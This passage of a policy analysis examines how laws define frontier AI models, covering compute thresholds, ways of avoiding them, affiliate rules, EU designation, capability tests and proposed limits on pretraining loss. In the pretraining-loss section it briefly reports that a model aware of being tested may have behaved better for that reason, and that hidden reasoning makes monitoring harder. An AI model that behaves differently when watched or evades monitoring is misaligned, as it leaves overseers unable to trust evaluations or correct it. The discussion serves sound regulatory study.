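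In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible city department, which relied mostly on complaints, had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Their finding is better evidence of violations than the low number of audits published by companies, because the auditors were looking for signs that a company used a covered tool. But confirming a violation would still require finding out how much weight the employer gave its software.

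### Have AI developers stayed below compute thresholds?

There is very little direct evidence that any developer has reduced or rearranged its training to stay below 10^25 or 10^26 operations. No company has publicly said it did so, and no regulator has published a case of it.

Bunching would be hard to detect even if it were common. Chen and colleagues had official figures for 300,000 firms a year, but only a few dozen AI models are near the thresholds, and their developers rarely disclose training compute. Suppose five models each used 9 × 10^25 operations and outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The estimates could then fall anywhere between 4.5 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^26, and the cluster just below 10^26 would disappear. Economists would also have to know what the distribution of training compute would have looked like without the laws, which is difficult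 when training methods change every few months.

Low compute has several innocent explanations, of which efficiency is the most important. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models were trained with little compute, which fits this explanation. The company has also asked for a lower threshold, which a company trying to avoid the law would be unlikely to do.

A firm may also stay below a threshold because chips are scarce. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the standard formula. That is about a third of the EU's threshold, but American export controls on advanced chips are a much more likely reason for the lower figure than European law.

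A company may also have reason to train a smaller model, even if a larger one would be better, because the smaller one costs less to run for customers. A model with half as many parameters takes about half as much computing to produce each word, and a company with hundreds of millions of users may save more from this than it spent on training. Companies also need chips for experiments and for running models that reason at length, so a modest training run may just mean that they had better uses for their chips.

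AI developers have probably had little incentive so far to stay below the thresholds. Under SB 53, crossing 10^26 operations mostly means that a developer has to publish documents and report certain incidents. That costs little compared with a training run worth tens of millions of dollars, and a developer that released a weaker model to stay below the threshold could lose customers. A developer that already has one frontier model needs a safety framework anyway, so it would save less by keeping its next model below the threshold. In China, by contrast, a firm could save several times what it spent to reach the threshold. AI developers would have a stronger incentive if legislatures attached mandatory monitoring, outside testing or waiting periods to the same thresholds.

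If a developer trains a smaller model because of the law, whether that is a problem depends on how well the proxy tracks risk. If the smaller model is also weaker, as Heim and Koessler expected, the law has reduced risk. French firms that stay at 49 employees are an unintended side effect, since France did not set out to keep firms small. A compute threshold would have a similar side effect if developers gave up useful training but their models stayed just as dangerous.

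A regulator with confidential access could find out more than outside researchers. It could compare the planned size of a training run with its final size, and ask why the plan changed. It could also compare models from companies the law covers with models from companies it does not, as Chen and colleagues did with foreign-owned firms.

### Counting all the training together

Legislators have written rules against avoidance without waiting for evidence of it. Most of these rules reduce the benefit of arranging the same activity differently.

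The most important rule for compute is cumulative counting. If a law counted each training run separately, a developer could stay below a threshold of 10^26 operations by splitting the training into stages, such as 6 × 10^25 for the original run, 3 × 10^25 for further training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. SB 53 adds the developer's later training to the original run, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model counts as a frontier model. The EU also counts cumulatively.

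Cumulative counting also affects developers that are not trying to avoid the law. A company that improves an old model every few months will eventually cross the threshold, even if no single improvement changes the risk much. Cumulative counting also requires good records, because someone may have to add up work that different teams did over several years.

The rule is harder to apply when a second company does the later training. That company may not know the original total, and it would be unreasonable to hold the first company responsible for work it did not control. The EU's one-third rule is meant to determine when the second company should take on duties of its own.

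### Grouping affiliated companies

SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates toward its $500 million threshold, so a large company can't avoid the threshold by moving its AI research into a subsidiary that sells nothing. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that have the same owner. If a laboratory earns $20 million a year and its parent earns $5 billion, the laboratory is above the threshold.

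Grouping works well where ownership is clear, and tax and competition authorities have long used similar rules. But it depends on how control is defined. A large company may own 30% of a start-up, supply all its chips and buy most of its output without legally controlling it. Such arrangements are common in the AI industry for ordinary commercial reasons, so a rule that treated every major investor as an affiliate would cover many start-ups that are small and independent.

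### Estimating compute before training

Some duties begin before a model is finished, so they depend on the developer's own estimate of whether it will meet a threshold. SB 53 covers a company that has started training and intends to cross the law's threshold. In the EU, the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission can start as soon as a provider learns that its model will meet the EU threshold.

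The regulator can compare an advance estimate with the final total. A developer that changes its plans has to explain the difference, and a dated original plan makes it harder to invent a reason afterwards. The UK similarly requires some firms to notify HMRC of an R&D claim within six months of the end of the accounting period.

Honest estimates will often be wrong, however. A developer that plans to use 9.5 × 10^25 operations and needs 8% more will use about 1.03 × 10^26. A company may also end a run early because the model has stopped improving. A regulator should therefore expect some models to finish on the other side of the threshold from their estimates. It would learn more from a company's errors if they always went in the same direction.

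### Tests of purpose

Rules about totals and ownership cover only arrangements the drafters thought of. Some laws therefore add a test of purpose. European tax authorities can ignore an arrangement that is not genuine if one of its main purposes was to obtain a tax advantage that defeats the aim of the law. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms, forbids companies from splitting up their services to stay below its thresholds.

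SB 53's definitions contain no such test. In the EU, the Commission can designate models below the compute threshold, which partly serves the same purpose without requiring anyone to prove a motive. A developer that stops just short of 10^25 operations cannot be sure of escaping the stricter duties, so it has less reason to stop there.

Purpose tests can cover new arrangements, but they bring back the difficulty that the Chinese and British authorities struggled with. A company might make a training run smaller because chips are scarce, because it has a better algorithm, because a lawyer advised it to, or perhaps for all three reasons. Investigators would need internal emails and planning documents to tell these reasons apart, and might still find several. Companies also lose some certainty because they can no longer rely on the number alone. A purpose test is probably most useful in clear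 cases, such as when a company divides a project on paper but the same staff still run it as a whole.

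## Keeping a definition current

An AI definition can stop working even if no company tries to avoid it, because training methods improve while the wording stays the same. Legislators can respond in at least five ways. They can have experts revise the definition, let officials change its numerical threshold, let officials name individual models, measure capability instead of compute, or regulate companies instead of models.

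### Revision by experts

The OECD revised the Frascati Manual in 1970, 1976, 1981, 1994, 2002 and 2015, at intervals of five to thirteen years. National experts agree on the wording, and each country's statistics office then applies it. A compute threshold would need revising far more often. If training efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of nearly 8,000 (6^5) in five years, the shortest of those intervals.

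Each revision also makes earlier figures incomparable with later ones, unless at least one year is measured under both definitions. Suppose recorded R&D is 100 in 2024 and 105 in 2025 under the old definition, and 126 in 2025 under the new one. Multiplying the 2024 figure by 1.2 (126 ÷ 105) gives an estimate of 120 under the new definition, so growth is still 5%. This method assumes that the newly included work grew as fast as the rest. It also requires firms to answer two sets of questions for a year.

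Changing a legal definition can also make counts from different years hard to compare. From 2027, California must publish a yearly summary of critical safety incidents. If the Legislature widened the definition of an incident in 2028, the count would probably rise, and readers could mistake the increase for evidence that models had become more dangerous.

When experts revise a definition, the usual problem is that the carefully written result arrives late. They can respond faster by adding worked examples, such as the Frascati Manual's pumps and icebreakers, because the definition itself stays the same. The OECD's guidance on software took about four months to go from draft to final version. The European Commission also uses worked examples in its guidelines on general-purpose models. But a new example cannot change a number in a law, and it doesn't help a company whose product falls between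 two examples.

### Letting officials change the number

The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's compute thresholds when they no longer reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by writing a delegated act. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. A new threshold could therefore apply within about a year, without new legislation.

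The Commission does not appear to have used this power. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* described an internal note that made a review of the threshold a priority for the year and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold was still 10^25 in late August, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

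The act's wording may be part of the reason. It gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could justify a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but more efficient hardware makes computing cheaper, which can be a reason to raise it. Any change would also annoy somebody, so officials may find it easier to leave the number alone, which is the typical error when powers are delegated.

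California's officials have less power, because in the yearly review under SB 53 the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, which the Legislature would have to adopt. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, so the review had not changed any definition by early December 2026. A bill passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect on 1 January 2028. By then, at the sixfold rate, the compute needed for a given capability would be about a sixth of what it was when the department made its recommendation.

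The department must also consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer. All three criteria favor compute over capability tests, although Bommasani and colleagues had advised California to be ready to replace a metric as well as update its value. The European Commission can add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act, but it probably could not remove the compute presumption that way.

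Other legislatures have copied California's threshold, which makes it harder to update. New York and Illinois use it, and so does the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in the US House of Representatives. If California alone changed its threshold, companies would have to classify the same model differently in different states. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. This would reduce the differences between states, but the federal center would have to work out how to measure those capabilities.

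### Designating models one at a time

Under Article 51, the Commission can designate a general-purpose model as having systemic risk. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to the high-impact capabilities that the act otherwise presumes from compute. Annex XIII lists what the Commission considers:

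- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or substitutes such as the cost, duration or energy use of training
- the types of input and output, such as biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered businesses use it
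- the number of registered end users

The annex has no formula for weighing these factors. That lets the Commission respond to a danger nobody foresaw, but makes its decisions hard to predict.

The provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the provider has to use the model's capabilities to show that the model does not present a systemic risk. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment, but only with new reasons and after at least six months. It may well have new reasons by then, because the act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and a leading model can become ordinary within a year.

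Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) criticise this comparison in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. They point out that models well behind the frontier can also cause widespread manipulation or discrimination, yet the criteria in Annex XIII remain tied to the most advanced models. The criticism also applies to biology, because a model that can help design a pathogen does not become safer when a competitor releases a better one.

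Designation also takes staff. When the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, its evaluation unit had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If each assessment took four people two months, the whole unit could assess 54 models a year if it did no other work. Providers below the threshold have no duty to notify the Commission, so officials have to find those models themselves, and their most likely error is to miss one that none of them has heard of.

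### Testing what a model can do

A law could instead cover any model that passes a test of a dangerous ability, such as solving practical problems in growing a virus. This criterion is closest to what legislators care about, but the test results come too late to make a developer protect the model from theft during training.

Tests also saturate. If two models score 97 and 99 on a 100-question test, it is hard to tell from the scores how much better the second one is, so somebody has to write harder questions. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

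The result also depends on the tester's effort. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 20% of attempts. The chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%.

A law that covered models with at least a 50% chance of success would cover this model if testers allowed ten attempts, but not if they allowed one. Better prompts and tools can also raise the score, and a company that wants a low score has little reason to look for them. The law would therefore have to specify the test procedure or have outsiders run the test. Even careful testers can miss an ability that a determined user later finds.

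### Pretraining loss as a limit

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI companies base voluntary limits on a measure that is available earlier. Pretraining loss is calculated from the probability that a base model, before any later training, gives to each token that actually comes next in a text:

loss = average of −ln(probability)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives three successive tokens in a text probabilities of 50%, 25% and 50%, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.92. Its perplexity is about 2.5, which is the average uncertainty of choosing between two or three equally likely tokens.

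Pachocki argues that most AI methods use intelligence gained by training a predictor on a very large body of data, so progress in prediction is a good guide to progress in AI. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists further reasons for the proposal. Loss summarises a wide range of abilities in one number, saturates less easily than benchmarks, and can serve as a warning of abilities that nobody has tested yet. Companies can also measure it before reinforcement learning, which may itself be risky.

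Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He considers loss an excellent research tool but has three objections to using it as a limit. One is that loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. His examples combine OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
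| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A ban on losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also differed in capability, with scores rising from 130 to 140.5, although all three had a loss of about 0.279. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as concluding that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

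Kaplan also objects that a limit would corrupt the measure. A company near the limit would want its loss to look worse, and could easily raise it by changing how it ends the training run or by training partly for a different objective. This would not hurt its business, because customers do not pay for a low loss. But to lower its score on a broad capability index, the company would have to make its product worse or lie.

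The remaining objection concerns safety. If companies could not improve their base models, they would probably use smaller ones and rely on much heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. According to 机器之心, Anthropic compared four models that had gone through similar later training. In its automated audits, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misalignment and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, where lower is better. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly acknowledges, because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. Better base models can also do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan expects monitoring models to improve too.

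Setting one limit for every company would also be hard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that scores depend on the data and on how a company divides text into tokens. If one model divides a passage into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.9, its total loss is 900. A model with the same total but 800 tokens has an average of 1.125 and looks worse. A regulator could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, but every company would still have to use the same test data. OpenAI measured its losses on its own code and Anthropic used different data, so their figures can't be compared.

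A given fall in loss also doesn't always take the same time. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A limit that seemed seven years away at the old rate would be reached in about one year at the new rate.

Kaplan's first objection seems to rule out using loss alone, because a policy meant to hold back the most capable models should not let the more capable o3 through before GPT-4.5. Loss could still serve as an early warning, as Kaplan proposes. He would add a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly argues that AI's share of development work and progress in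 monitoring deserve at least as much attention as measures of performance.

### Regulating the company

SB 53 already uses revenue to decide which frontier developers have the heavier duties. A law could drop the test for models and cover every AI company above a certain size. The legislature would set the threshold, and accountants would apply it once a year. Coverage would not change when someone found a better training method, and it would extend to unfinished and internal models. Nobody would have to decide whether a modified model was a new one.

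Revenue is easy to check, but a well-funded laboratory can train powerful models before it sells anything. Research spending reflects a company's ambitions better, although it brings back the question of what counts as research. Suppose a law covers companies that spend more than $100 million on research. One company spends $85 million on researchers and training runs, plus $25 million on labelling data that its ordinary products also use. If the law followed the OECD's rule that data work counts only when it serves the research project alone, the company would report $85 million and not be covered. If the law counted all the labelling, the company would report $110 million and be covered.

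Firms exaggerate their research when claiming tax relief but would want to understate it when reporting against this threshold. A regulator could compare the tax claim with the declaration. A company that had claimed relief on $110 million and declared only $85 million would struggle to explain the difference.

A law can also measure size by the number of users. Hacker and colleagues describe how the EU's Digital Services Act places special duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A user threshold suits harms that grow with an audience, such as disinformation, but it suits biological weapons poorly because one user may be enough to cause the harm.

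The main objection to regulating by company size is that it exempts small firms and many open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A small developer may earn almost nothing from a model it gives away, while thousands of people run copies on their own computers. If a large company publishes a model, the law can at least impose duties before release. Company size is a reasonable proxy for danger only while small companies can't afford to build dangerous models, and more efficient training is making those models cheaper.

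### One model under all five approaches

Suppose a company with $20 million of revenue finishes training a model in March 2027 and releases it in the EU and California in June. Training it used 4 × 10^25 operations, which would cost between $28 million and $50 million at the chip prices discussed earlier, so investors paid for most of it. The model is unremarkable at most tasks but matches the best models at biology. The table is based on the assumption that the model can do a wide enough range of tasks to be general-purpose under EU law.

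| Approach | Would it cover the model? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| Revision by experts | Only if the new wording covered biological ability | Probably years after release |
| EU threshold, which the Commission can change | Yes, at the present 10^25 | During training |
| California threshold, after yearly review | Only if the Legislature lowered it from 10^26 | Ordinarily January 2028 at the earliest |
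| Designation by the Commission | Possibly, if the presumption did not already apply | After officials learned of the model |
| Biology test | Yes, if the law made this company take it | Between March and June 2027 |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Probably not, since the model is behind the leaders overall | Not applicable |
| Company revenue above $500 million | No | Only if the company grew or a large one bought it |

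The EU covers this model because its threshold is low, not because anyone has kept the threshold current. If the Commission raised it to 10^26 to match the frontier, the presumption would no longer apply to the model. The Commission could still designate the model and cite its results in biology, but the company would answer, correctly overall, that it is not equivalent to the most advanced general-purpose models. The same argument could help the company rebut the presumption today, though the biology results would count heavily against it.

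In California, lowering the threshold to 10^25 would achieve less than the table suggests. The model would already have been on sale for seven months by January 2028, so the company would probably have to publish a transparency report only when it released a new or substantially modified model. It would have to report critical safety incidents from January 2028, but it would not need a safety framework, because its revenue is too low.

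A biology test is the most direct measure, and its results come in time to affect the release. But someone first has to decide which companies must test their models. Testing every new model would be expensive, so a legislature would probably still need a compute threshold as a first filter, set in this case well below 4 × 10^25.

### The cost of changing the rules often

Frequent updates would fix some of these gaps, but they would also make the law less predictable, a conflict that Bertuzzi expects to be an early test for the AI Act. Companies plan large training runs months ahead. If a developer starts a run of 9 × 10^25 operations under a threshold of 10^26, and the legislature lowers the threshold to 5 × 10^25 halfway through, the law will cover the model even though the developer's plans haven't changed. The developer can still publish the required documents, but it cannot go back and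 protect the model from theft during the first half of training.

Repeated changes also reward companies that wait. When the EU postponed its high-risk rules a few days before many of them were due to apply, companies that had already paid to comply were worse off than competitors that had done nothing. Each revision gives lobbyists another chance to narrow the definition, as happened with SB 53's definition of an incident shortly before the bill passed.

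The harm from changing a definition frequently depends on the duty attached to it. A company can start reporting incidents within weeks, so a yearly change in who must report would do little harm. Companies need much more notice of duties that affect the design of a training run or require expensive outside tests.

A legislature could write the changes into the law in advance. For example, it could lower a threshold of 10^26 sixfold every year, which would bring it to 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. Companies could plan for that, but the forecast of efficiency gains might be wrong. If efficiency improved only 2.5-fold a year, the threshold should have fallen only to 1.6 × 10^25, and the law would cover many models much weaker than those it was written for.

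A legislature could instead revise the threshold on a fixed date, publish the new number a year ahead, and classify each model by the threshold in force when its training began. Developers would then know their duties before spending any money. But older models would keep their exemptions. The small company's biology model, for example, would stay outside California's definition even after the Legislature lowered the threshold, unless the company trained it further.
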